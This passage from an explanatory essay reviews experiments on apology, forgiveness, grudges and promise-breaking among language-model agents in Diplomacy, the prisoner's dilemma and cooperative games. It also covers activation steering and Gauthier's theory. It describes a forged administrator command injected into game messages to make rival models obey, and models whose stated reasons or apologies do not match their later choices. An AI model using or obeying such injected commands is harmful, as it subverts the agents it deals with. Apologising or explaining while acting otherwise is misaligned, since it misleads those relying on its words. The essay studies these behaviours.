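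Mistral Small responded to an apology but not to an argument, which is slight evidence against calculation, at least for this model. An apology doesn't change the position on the board, whereas a good argument might show Austria that destroying Turkey would mostly help Russia. But the arguments may have been poor, and a small model may simply respond to a contrite tone.

The experiment also isn't a close test of how trust is repaired after a betrayal. The instructions don't mention any promise that Turkey had broken. They describe Turkey as the target of a long campaign, so it may have been apologising to its attackers. The researchers assigned the apology, just as they assigned the lie, so it wasn't a sign of regret.

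A changed label is weak evidence of restored trust. The phase ended before any orders could show whether the powers that had softened towards Turkey also stopped attacking it. To test whether an apology restores trust, researchers could put a broken promise by Turkey into the record, replay the turn with and without an apology, and count the units each victim sends against Turkey.

### What agents do after saying sorry

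Simpler games let researchers follow an apology with a choice. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) did this using the prisoner's dilemma and four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Each model played only against a copy of itself.

The agents tried to avoid penalty points, and the researchers used three versions of the penalties:

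| Last round | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
| One defected | 0 for the defector, 10 for the other | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Both defected | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |

The researchers told the agents how this last round had ended, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated, rather than having them play it. Each agent then decided privately whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. After seeing each other's decisions, messages and reasons, both agents chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the trial ended.

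Running each combination of four outcomes, three sets of penalties and four models ten times gave 480 trials. In another 7,680 trials, the agents also received one of 16 histories describing how an earlier round had ended and who had apologised for it. A further 480 trials allowed compensation, for a total of 8,640.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Claude's and Mistral's apologies depended less on whether they had defected. When the agents had a history, Claude apologised only 14 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited. The difference was more than 95 points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Mistral apologised slightly more often after being exploited.

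Claude even apologised after both agents had cooperated, though in the trials with free apologies it did so only under the harsh penalties. Under those penalties, each agent still loses 5 points when both cooperate, and Claude may have mistaken that loss for a failure. Some of its messages show such confusion. In one of the compensation trials, Claude described a round of mutual cooperation as playing safe, then proposed "cooperating" by choosing the option that meant defecting.

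The table shows how often each agent cooperated after a free apology, with and without a history. "Other agent" means the apologiser's partner, who was its victim in the first two columns.

| Model | Apologiser had defected alone: apologiser cooperated | Victim cooperated | Both had defected: apologiser cooperated | Other agent cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
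| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini reliably predicted that it would cooperate, but one from Mistral had almost no predictive value. After both agents had defected, Mistral was more likely to cooperate if it did not apologise, doing so 94% of the time.

Claude's victims cooperated 76% of the time when they received an apology and 46% of the time when they didn't. The apologies may explain some of this difference. But Claude chose when to apologise, and its victim was another copy of Claude with the same information. Whatever led Claude to apologise in some trials may therefore also have affected whether the victim cooperated.

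Claude's apologies also depended on whether earlier ones had been mutual. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials if the history showed that both agents had apologised the previous time, but in only 23% if only Claude had. GPT-5.5 and Gemini kept apologising for their defections in both cases.

The strangest result is that Mistral apologised after being exploited and then defected. In all 30 trials where its partner had exploited it and the two had no history, both agents apologised and then both defected. Mistral had cooperated in the scripted round, so this was a switch to defection, although the paper's abstract describes it as continuing to defect. Apart from the apology, it looks like ordinary retaliation. When the two agents had a history, they returned to mutual cooperation in 103 of 480 such trials, and in nearly all of those 103 the earlier round had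 also been cooperative.

The agents' stated reasons were no better a guide to what happened next. When Claude had exploited its partner and gave repairing trust as its reason, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of trials, compared with about 23% when Mistral had done the same. Ufeoshi and colleagues caution against reading such mismatches as deliberate deception, because a model can also misread the rules or write its message without regard to its later choice.

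### An apology with a payment

In the last 480 trials, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. Suppose agent *i* has a penalty of *p*ᵢ and takes over *c*ᵢ points, while agent *j* takes over *c*ⱼ. The new penalties are

*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ and *p*ⱼ′ = *p*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ − *c*ᵢ

In one trial, a Gemini agent defected against a cooperating partner, which left the agent with 0 penalty points and its partner with 10. The agent then apologised, proposed that both cooperate from then on, and took on 5 of its partner's penalty points, leaving each with 5. Both cooperated in the next round.

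Ohtsubo and Watanabe's condition helps to judge the size of that payment. Under the conventional penalties, an agent whose partner cooperates is penalised 0 points for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so betrayal gains it 2 points. A payment of 5 is more than a pure exploiter should be willing to make. Under the harsh penalties, betrayal gains 5 points, so the same payment would only cancel the profit. It would still fully compensate the victim, leaving it with a penalty of 5, the same as if both had cooperated. Under the conventional penalties, mutual cooperation would have given the victim a penalty of only 2, so the payment still leaves it 3 points worse off.

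After a one-sided defection, the models used the option very differently:

| Model | Apologies with a payment | Average payment | Apologiser then cooperated | Victim then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

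Both agents cooperated after every payment by GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Mistral always paid but almost never got cooperation in return. Claude's apologies were followed by mutual cooperation less often when it paid (3 of 14) than when it didn't (9 of 16), though with so few trials the difference could be chance. At least one of Claude's payments came with a proposal that both agents defect, which they then did.

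Mistral also gave the other agent points each time both had defected, 2 on average. If both agents gave the same number, the transfers cancelled out. Both cooperated in only 8 of those 30 trials.

Gemini provides the best evidence that payment matters to the victim, because it apologised every time but paid only sometimes. All eight victims who received a payment cooperated, compared with 4 of the 22 who received only an apology. If payment were unrelated to the victims' choices, a split that extreme would occur about once in 12,000 tries.

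The payments may not be what won the victims over, because the paying agents chose to pay and may also have written more persuasive messages. The option to pay also didn't make exploited Gemini agents more cooperative overall. When it was available, 12 of the 30 (40%) cooperated, compared with 46% when nobody could pay. This may be because an apology without payment is less convincing from someone who could have paid. The comparison is rough, however, because most of the trials with free apologies included a history.

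The models also gave up less than it appears. The new penalties appeared in the instructions for the next choice but affected nothing else, and the trial ended after that choice. A model made a sacrifice if it treats the points as its goal, but not if it is only writing what a contrite player would write.

### Does repair take more than words?

GPT-5.5 agents held almost no grudge, judged by what it took to win them back. In the compensation trials, exploited GPT-5.5 agents defected in 2 of 60 cases, compared with 28 for exploited Claude agents, 39 for Gemini agents and 59 for Mistral agents.

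It is also unclear whether GPT-5.5's forgiveness was calculated. In a single round, an agent always gets a lower penalty by defecting. But the instructions described the game as repeated, so an agent that expected more rounds could reasonably have accepted one loss to restart cooperation.

Neither words nor points got Mistral to cooperate again after it was betrayed. That looks more like a grudge, but a grudge isn't needed to explain it, because Mistral also defected often when it had no injury to avenge. It defected after many of its own apologies, including 12 of the 30 in which it had exploited its partner and then given up points.

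Gemini is the hardest to classify. The payment doesn't change the penalties for the next round, so a betrayer who has just paid can still gain by defecting again. A calculating victim would therefore value the payment only as evidence of what the betrayer would do. It added no such evidence, because Gemini agents also cooperated after all 22 of their unpaid apologies, but the victims could not have known this.

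Gemini's victims may have defected to equalize the penalties. A victim with 10 penalty points can defect once while the apologetic partner cooperates, which leaves each with 10. After a payment of 5, the two are already level, so the victim no longer has this reason to defect. The results with free apologies also fit this reading. When both Gemini agents had defected, neither was behind, and they almost always cooperated.

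Players who retaliate in this way can still return to cooperation. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe a strategy called contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts one defection in return without retaliating. A Gemini agent that apologised, cooperated and took a penalty of 10 was behaving as that strategy requires. The trials ended one round too early to show how its victim would respond. If the victim had then cooperated, its defection would have been a limited retaliation. If it had kept defecting for as long as the agent tolerated it, that would have been either a grudge or exploitation.

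### Recovering trust through good conduct

A betrayer can also try to win back trust by behaving well for long enough. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tracked this over a series of games and measured distrust by how much an agent paid to check its teammate's work.

Four agents must give a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent has one arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. It can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins. Agents therefore risk dying if they trust a wrong answer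 or check for too long.

The model under test played three of the agents. The fourth, called D, was a program that answered correctly or incorrectly on a fixed schedule. Some models are more cautious than others by default, so Chen compared each one with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. An agent that checked less than the version without memory had come to trust its team.

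The first three numeric columns show the average number of checks per game. The last two show the share of those checks aimed at D's puzzle.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only | Checks aimed at D: no memory | After that one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
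| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When their teammate was reliable, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. The two smaller models cut theirs much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. One of the Opus agents said the earlier games had established a reliable pattern, so it no longer needed to check.

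Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. The four larger models came to trust a teammate with a clean record within a few games. After a failure in the first game, checking fell only gradually over the next ten, and for most models it stayed above the level for a teammate who had never failed. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as much as if it had no record of D. Sonnet, an exception Chen doesn't mention in the description, checked no more on average after one failure than with a perfect teammate.

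GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed much of their renewed checking at D, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team, including agents who had made no mistake. The two Claude models may have done this because they were less sure who was at fault, not because they blamed everyone. The agents never saw D give a wrong answer and had to infer it from conflicting answers to the same puzzle or from the death of a volunteer.

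Opus and Sonnet singled out D more when it failed twice in a row. After D failed in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%. When D failed in the first and fifth games instead, the shares were only 37% and 24%, even though the second failure was more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story about each teammate from game to game, and that two failures make a simple story, "D is unreliable", only when they come together.

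Part of this difference comes from the way Chen averaged the games. When the two failures come early, every game in the average follows both, but when they are spread out, three of the nine games follow only one. If the agents had responded only to the number of failures, the spread schedule would have produced shares of about 43% for Opus and 46% for Sonnet. The actual figures are lower, so timing seems to matter too, though the effect is clear only for Sonnet. With ten runs per schedule, the comparison is still rough.

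The order of good and bad conduct also mattered, but in opposite directions for different models. In one schedule, D was reliable for three games, failed twice and was then reliable again. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the two failures came at the start, as if the good opening had earned D some credit. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D after the later failures and 82% after the early ones, while Gemini aimed 43% and 21%. These two models stayed more suspicious when D failed after a reliable start, which is closer to what one might expect after a stab by an old ally in Diplomacy.

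Agents can stay suspicious long after it stops being useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking until it was too late to act. In the schedules where D failed, only 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's, and 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents happened because nobody had volunteered a password. Flash checked just as much when D had a perfect record, so its checking reflected general caution rather than a grudge against D.

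### When the other player meant it

D makes mistakes, but it doesn't betray anyone. It gains nothing from a wrong answer, makes no promises, and wants the same result as its teammates. Checking D's work doesn't hurt D, so an agent that checks it more often is protecting itself, which McCullough and colleagues don't count as revenge. Chen's measure can show how long an agent remains wary and of whom, but not whether the agent would accept a loss to harm a teammate who had cheated it, or refuse to work with that teammate once cooperation was safe.

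For people, a lie seems to limit how far trust can recover. In a laboratory study by Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (*Promises and lies*, 2006), participants whose partner had acted in an untrustworthy way trusted that partner again after seeing a consistent run of trustworthy acts. Participants who had also been deceived never fully recovered their trust, even after trustworthy acts, an apology and a promise, according to a manuscript of the same study (*Promises and Lies*, 2013). A promise to change sped up recovery, but less so after deception.

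Ufeoshi and colleagues' agents hadn't been deceived either, because the scripted defector that exploited them had made no promise in the round before. Both experiments with language models therefore cover exploitation without deception, the kind of injury from which people recover best. In Diplomacy, a stab usually follows a promise of peace, as it did at Trieste. If language models resemble people in this respect, a betrayed ally would be harder to win back than either experiment suggests.

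Chen's game could be adapted to test whether agents react to the lie itself or only protect themselves from wrong answers. D could earn a coin whenever its wrong answer got a teammate killed, and in half the runs it could first assure the others that its answer was correct. If D's record is the same in both halves, an agent that is only protecting itself should check D's work about as often in each. An agent that checks more after a false assurance, and keeps doing so after D stops earning coins for wrong answers, would be reacting to the lie.

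## Does a lasting disposition or the prompt drive the behaviour?

A model might stay hostile to an ally who lied to it because training gave it a lasting tendency to retaliate against betrayers. It might instead be playing a character of a kind common in human writing about Diplomacy and revenge. Or the hostility might come from the prompt, which contains the game instructions and the model's notes from earlier turns.

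Other players would want to know whether a model's behaviour comes from its training, the character it is playing, or the wording of its prompt. A trained tendency should follow the model from game to game. A character could change with the country the model plays, and an effect of the wording lasts only until somebody changes the prompt.

### Rewriting the instructions

Many language models waste their turns in Diplomacy by ordering units to stay where they are. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times to make the models more aggressive, and recorded how often Mistral Small still gave hold orders:

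| Instructions | Main message | Hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.9% |
| First rewrite | Support your own attacks first, then your allies' moves | 45.8% |
| Second rewrite | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even failed attacks tie enemies down | 40.8% |
| Third rewrite | Holding never wins, so name the centres you will capture | 24.1% |

The third version also told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 out of 10 games with the original instructions. With the third version, it won 9 out of 10 and captured nearly twice as many centres. If the instructions made no difference, a gap that wide would occur only about 2% of the time.

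Stronger models also responded to the prompt, though not equally. According to Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, aggressive instructions turned OpenAI's GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 already played well on the basic instructions, with the best results of any model.

A model's passivity in this game is weak evidence about its character, because a few sentences in the prompt can remove most of it. The same may be true of loyalty, but these experiments measured holds and wins, not broken promises or revenge. Aggressive instructions would probably change how often a model keeps its promises even if its attitude to promises stayed the same, because a model that attacks more should break more promises of neutrality and keep more promises to join an attack.

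Instructions can't explain everything, because different models behave differently given the same instructions. In the promise-tracking games, Kimi-K2 broke about half its promises, and its rate varied less from game to game than the other three models' rates did. Duffy and colleagues infer from this that Kimi-K2 betrays steadily while the others respond more to circumstances. Most models also rated their rivals as enemies once they grew strong, whereas Claude Opus 4, by Every's account, became friendlier.

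Differences like these must come from the models, and so mostly from training. But Kimi-K2's steady rate comes from only eight games, all played as France. When it played Turkey against o3, it gave in to every demand. Its rate may have looked steady just because the researchers kept the conditions the same.

Training also determines how easily instructions change a model's behaviour, which matters for deterrence because other players can write instructions too. In Duffy and colleagues' persuasion experiment, where six powers rated Turkey as an enemy, one of Turkey's methods was to insert a fake administrator's command into its messages, ordering the recipient to obey Turkey and reply "Yes, my liege". This succeeded in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lying, and improved the victims' ratings of Turkey by more than twice as much as the most successful ordinary method. GPT-4.1 mini persuaded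 hardly anyone by other means but succeeded with this one.

A player that drops its hostility in response to a forged order can't deter anyone who knows how to forge one. However, Mistral Small played all the victims, so other models may be harder to fool.

### A grudge kept in a diary

A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same throughout a game of Diplomacy, and the harness carries only text from one turn to the next. If the model playing Austria still holds a grudge against Italy in 1905 for taking Trieste in 1901, the grudge can only have carried over through its diary, its goals, its label for Italy or the list of past orders, and deleting all of these would remove it.

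A grudge can still be a commitment if it depends on a record of the betrayal. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents also relied on a record of who had broken a contract, and erasing it would have returned them to maximising their own chance of winning. But something other than the record determines how an agent responds to the betrayal. In a Sanctioning Agent it is a formula, and in a language model it could be a trained tendency, a character or an instruction.

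The model writes its own notes, however, so a grievance lasts only if the model keeps copying it forward.

Duffy and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to testing this. They had noticed that orders from earlier rounds influenced the models, so they removed the order history from the prompt Devstral-Small used to choose its moves. More of its orders then succeeded. They did not check whether the powers also became less hostile to those that had attacked them.

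Their method of replaying a single turn could answer that question, and 120 replays cost less than $10. Suppose Italy has taken Trieste after promising peace, while Russia, an equally dangerous neighbour, has kept its word. Researchers could replay Austria's next turn with different parts of the record removed, and count how many units Austria sends against Italy and how many against Russia.

| What Austria's model receives | What extra hostility to Italy would suggest |
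|---|---|
| The full record | A grudge, or a reasonable fear of another attack |
| Past orders, but no diary, goals or labels | The attack itself is enough, without the broken promise |
| Only the current position | Something about the board explains it, and no memory is needed |
| An honest Italy, plus an invented diary entry about a betrayal | A written complaint is enough, whether or not it is true |

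Comparing the first two rows would be especially useful. The order history shows that Italy attacked Trieste but not that it had promised peace, because the prompt includes only the current turn's messages. If deleting the diary makes Austria noticeably less hostile, then its hostility depended partly on either the lie or its own written complaint, and the invented entry would help to tell which.

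Researchers could also give one model's diary to another, such as Kimi-K2's to Gemini. If Gemini then treats Italy as Kimi-K2 would have, the diary is driving the behaviour. If the two models respond differently to the same diary, the difference must come from their training.

### Playing a part

The instructions for these games encourage some role-play. They tell the model that it is playing as Germany, for example, and describe the goal of 18 centres as "world domination". The models often respond in character. Duffy and colleagues record that when o3's Russia demanded that Kimi-K2's Turkey disband its last fleet, o3 addressed Kimi-K2 as the Sultan and signed as Tsar Nicholas. Kimi-K2 replied in the same style, agreeing to end its resistance "with dignity".

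That exchange allows another reading of Kimi-K2's strange helpfulness in defeat. Kimi-K2 might have given its conqueror useful intelligence because it was trained to be agreeable, or because it was playing a beaten monarch who surrenders graciously, as in a historical novel. But a vengeful Sultan would have fit the genre equally well, so the role alone doesn't explain why Kimi-K2 was helpful instead.

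Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds make the general argument in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest describing a chatbot as a system that plays characters, having learned from human text how such characters talk. They give the example of twenty questions. An honest human player thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a language model may not have settled on one. If someone regenerates the model's final answer, it may name a different object each time, and each will be consistent with its earlier answers.

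A promise in Diplomacy may be similar. When a model playing Italy assures Austria of peace, a loyal ally or a traitor waiting for a chance to attack could say the same thing, and the model may not yet have settled into either role. Replaying the fall turn several times might show Italy keeping its promise in some runs and breaking it in others. There might then be no definite answer to whether Italy meant its spring promise.

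Every reports that R1's personality changed with its country in the tournament, which fits this account well. Every's organiser also describes R1 as leaning into role-play. But Every mentions the changes in only half a sentence and gives no figures, so it isn't clear how large or regular they were.

Still, a model that is playing a part can be committed to retaliating. If a model playing a proud Sultan retaliates whenever someone betrays it, even when this loses it a centre, its neighbours have as much reason to leave it alone as if the pride were real. Shanahan and his co-authors similarly argue that a system playing a character bent on survival could do as much harm as a person who really was. The model doesn't have to retaliate every time. In the earlier example, Austria deterred Italy as long as the probability of retaliation was above one half. A model that retaliates in 60 replays out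 of 100 meets that condition, provided that Italy knows how likely it is to retaliate.

A role may change too easily for opponents to rely on it. If R1 is always fierce as Turkey and mild as England, an opponent who knows this can still rely on the pattern. But if its fierceness also depends on the wording of a message or on who else is playing, nobody could learn the pattern in a single game.

### Looking for forgiveness inside a model

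Behaviour alone may not separate a trained tendency from a role, so some researchers look at what happens inside the model. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, searched for a trait of forgiveness in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The method works like this:

1. The researchers describe the trait, in this case giving second chances and restoring trust "rather than holding grudges".
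2. Qwen answers a set of dilemmas, sometimes with an added instruction to be forgiving and sometimes with one to be wary.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, scores each answer for forgiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair only if the forgiving answer scores at least 50 and the wary one less.
4. They average the activations over each answer, then average the differences between the pairs.

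If *P*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are the average activations for the forgiving and the wary answer in pair *i*, and there are *n* pairs, the result is

*x* = (1/*n*) Σ (*P*ᵢ − *N*ᵢ)

This list of numbers is a direction, pointing from wary answers towards forgiving ones. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations *a* while the model writes:

*a*′ = *a* + β*x*

A positive β should make Qwen more forgiving, and a negative β less forgiving. Sun and Zhang steered the model at layer 20 of 28 and kept β between −3 and 3, because stronger steering tends to make the answers incoherent.

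The researchers tested the forgiveness direction in several games. In the trust game, Qwen has $100 and may send any part of it to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. Qwen is told that this partner returned nothing last time and, in one version, that the partner has apologised. In the punishment game, the partner has taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and Qwen can pay $5 to make the partner lose $15. In a third game, Qwen chooses between a partner who usually returned a fair share to others and one who usually kept everything.

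Steering Qwen towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving in every game, according to GPT-4.1 mini, but Qwen's choices in these three games became less forgiving. It sent less money in the trust game, was more willing to pay to punish and was less forgiving when choosing a partner. The trust results don't suggest that an apology prevented the drop in money sent.

Qwen's explanations suggest a possible reason. Under strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, it more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties or considered how much it might gain by investing. Perhaps talk of forgiveness keeps attention on the original wrong, which makes caution seem more fitting.

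Steering can change what a model does as well as what it writes. Sun and Zhang also found a direction for altruism, and when they steered Qwen along it, the average amount it gave away out of $100 rose from $15 to $55. But when Qwen had to compensate someone for a loss it had caused, the altruism rating of its words tripled between no steering and the strongest steering, while its payment rose by only half. Mistral showed the same gap between words and actions in the prisoner's dilemma, where it often apologised and then defected.

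Sun and Zhang built their direction for forgiveness from answers that Qwen wrote under instruction, so it captures the difference between two roles that Qwen can play. Finding such a direction doesn't show that a model has a forgiving or unforgiving disposition. The instructions for the wary role recommended healthy scepticism and protection from future harm, which is prudence rather than a grudge. To study revenge this way, a researcher would have to start with answers that favour hurting the betrayer even at some loss to oneself.

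Sun and Zhang's altruism results are closer to evidence of a disposition. Without any added instruction, Qwen's answers and activations looked much as they did when it was told to be selfish. Self-interest may therefore be its default in these games, though Sun and Zhang note that their activation direction may not capture selfishness.

They also found a partly separate direction for expecting forgiveness from others. Steering along it changed Qwen's predictions about a partner more than steering along the direction for Qwen's own forgiveness did. This could help explain why an agent refuses to renew an alliance, which its behaviour alone may not show. The agent may expect another betrayal, or it may be unwilling to forgive even a reformed betrayer. Researchers could change the expectation and see whether the agent still refuses.

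### Agents with a built-in affect variable

Designers can also build something like an emotion into an agent from the start. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, gave simulated agents a separate variable for each partner that measures how confident the agent is in its picture of that partner. They call the variable affective because some theories of emotion treat feelings as signals of how well one's expectations are working, but they don't claim that the agents feel anything. The agents, which are not language models, keep probabilities about each partner's character and attitude and use them to compare possible plans.

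After each round, confidence in a partner changes according to

φ = α log(*p*/0.5)

where *p* is the probability the agent had given to what the partner then did, and α sets how strongly the agent reacts. Suppose the agent was 90% sure that its partner would cooperate. If the partner does, φ is 0.59α. If it defects, *p* is only 0.1 and φ is −1.61α, so one surprising betrayal lowers confidence almost three times as strongly as one expected kindness raises it. High confidence makes the agent commit more firmly to the plan it already favours, and low confidence makes it more tentative.

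Shah and Pashea tested recovery from betrayal in a 200-round game with four partners. Each round, the agent chose a partner and invested up to 5 of its 10 points. The agent gained half a point for each point invested if the partner cooperated, and lost the whole investment if the partner defected. One partner was friendly and cooperative for 80 rounds, hostile and exploitative for the next 40, and then friendly again until the end.

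| | With the affect variable | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the last 80 rounds in which the agent chose the reformed partner | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| Average number of rounds before it returned | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Later payoff, compared with before the betrayal | 102% | 104% |

The two versions recovered almost equally well, though 20 runs per figure may be too few to detect a small real difference. The variable's settings mattered more than its presence. The share of rounds with the reformed partner ranged from 53% to 68%, depending on the agent's initial confidence and how quickly that confidence changed.

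This variable doesn't work as a grudge because its formula tracks whether the agent predicts its partner correctly, not whether the partner treats it well. A partner that betrays the agent every time soon becomes easy to predict, so confidence can rise again while the betrayals continue. Shah and Pashea also found that confidence built up in good times could keep affecting choices after the relationship had changed, which would make an agent slow to react to a betrayal.

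A betrayal changes a Sanctioning Agent's goal, whereas Shah and Pashea's variable changes only how firmly an agent acts on its beliefs. An agent will keep punishing when punishment no longer helps it only if its goal has changed, whatever the mechanism is called.

### Is loyalty that loses games a commitment?

The Claude models reportedly preferred peace even when it meant defeat, which may reflect a lasting disposition from training. Anthropic presumably didn't train them to win at Diplomacy, so the preference may carry over from their work as assistants.

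Loyalty of this kind binds the agent, but in Frank's theory it must also bring some benefit, which depends on what other players know. The philosopher David Gauthier examined the same condition in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a straightforward maximiser, who breaks any agreement when it gains by it, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps agreements with people of the same disposition. As MacIntosh outlines the reasoning in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because nothing else a person could practically do would benefit them more in dealings with others who share it.

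The argument works only if people can tell the two types apart. Gauthier thought that people are neither transparent nor opaque but "translucent", so that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing. How much better they have to judge depends on the payoffs. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get 6 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, while an exploiter gets 8 and its victim 3. Let

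- *r* be the share of constrained maximisers among the players,
- *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate,
- *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind and is exploited.

A constrained maximiser then expects 4 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, because it sometimes gains 2 by cooperating and sometimes loses 1 to an exploiter. A straightforward maximiser expects 4 + 4*rq*. The constrained disposition does better when

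*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*)

If half the players are constrained maximisers, the rate at which they recognise each other (*p*) has to be at least two and a half times the rate at which straightforward maximisers exploit them (*q*). With *p* at 80% and *q* at 20%, constrained maximisers expect 4.7 points and straightforward maximisers 4.4. If constrained maximisers can't tell the types apart at all, *p* is no higher than *q*. With both at 50%, they expect 4.25 points and straightforward maximisers 5. Constrained maximisers need better judgement when they are rare, and if they make up only one player in ten, *p* has to be more than 6.5 times *q*.

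Language models playing Diplomacy have little way to recognise which model they are facing. The prompts in Duffy and colleagues' harness name the countries but not the models playing them, so the model playing Austria can't know that Claude is playing Italy. Nothing carries over from earlier games. A rival can watch Claude's orders and messages during the game, but friendly messages may not distinguish it from o3, which also sent them for dozens of turns before it attacked. Even knowing that a rival is Claude might not be enough to predict whether it will keep its word, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice broke its word to the same partner in the game that o3 won as Germany.

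Two objections to Gauthier don't matter much here. Critics argued that a disposition may be useful to have but not rational to act on, since someone who seemed loyal and then cheated at the last moment would do better. They also complained that he never explained how people could give themselves such a disposition. But a developer can try to train the disposition into a model, and the model's partners need to know only whether the model will act on it.

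A more serious difficulty is that Claude's reported loyalty differs from the kind Gauthier defended. Gauthier's constrained maximiser refuses to cooperate with anyone it expects to cheat. By Every's account, Claude stayed peaceful even when that meant losing, so rivals who knew this would find it easier to exploit. Telling everyone which model was playing Austria would help Austria only if that model was also known to fight back.
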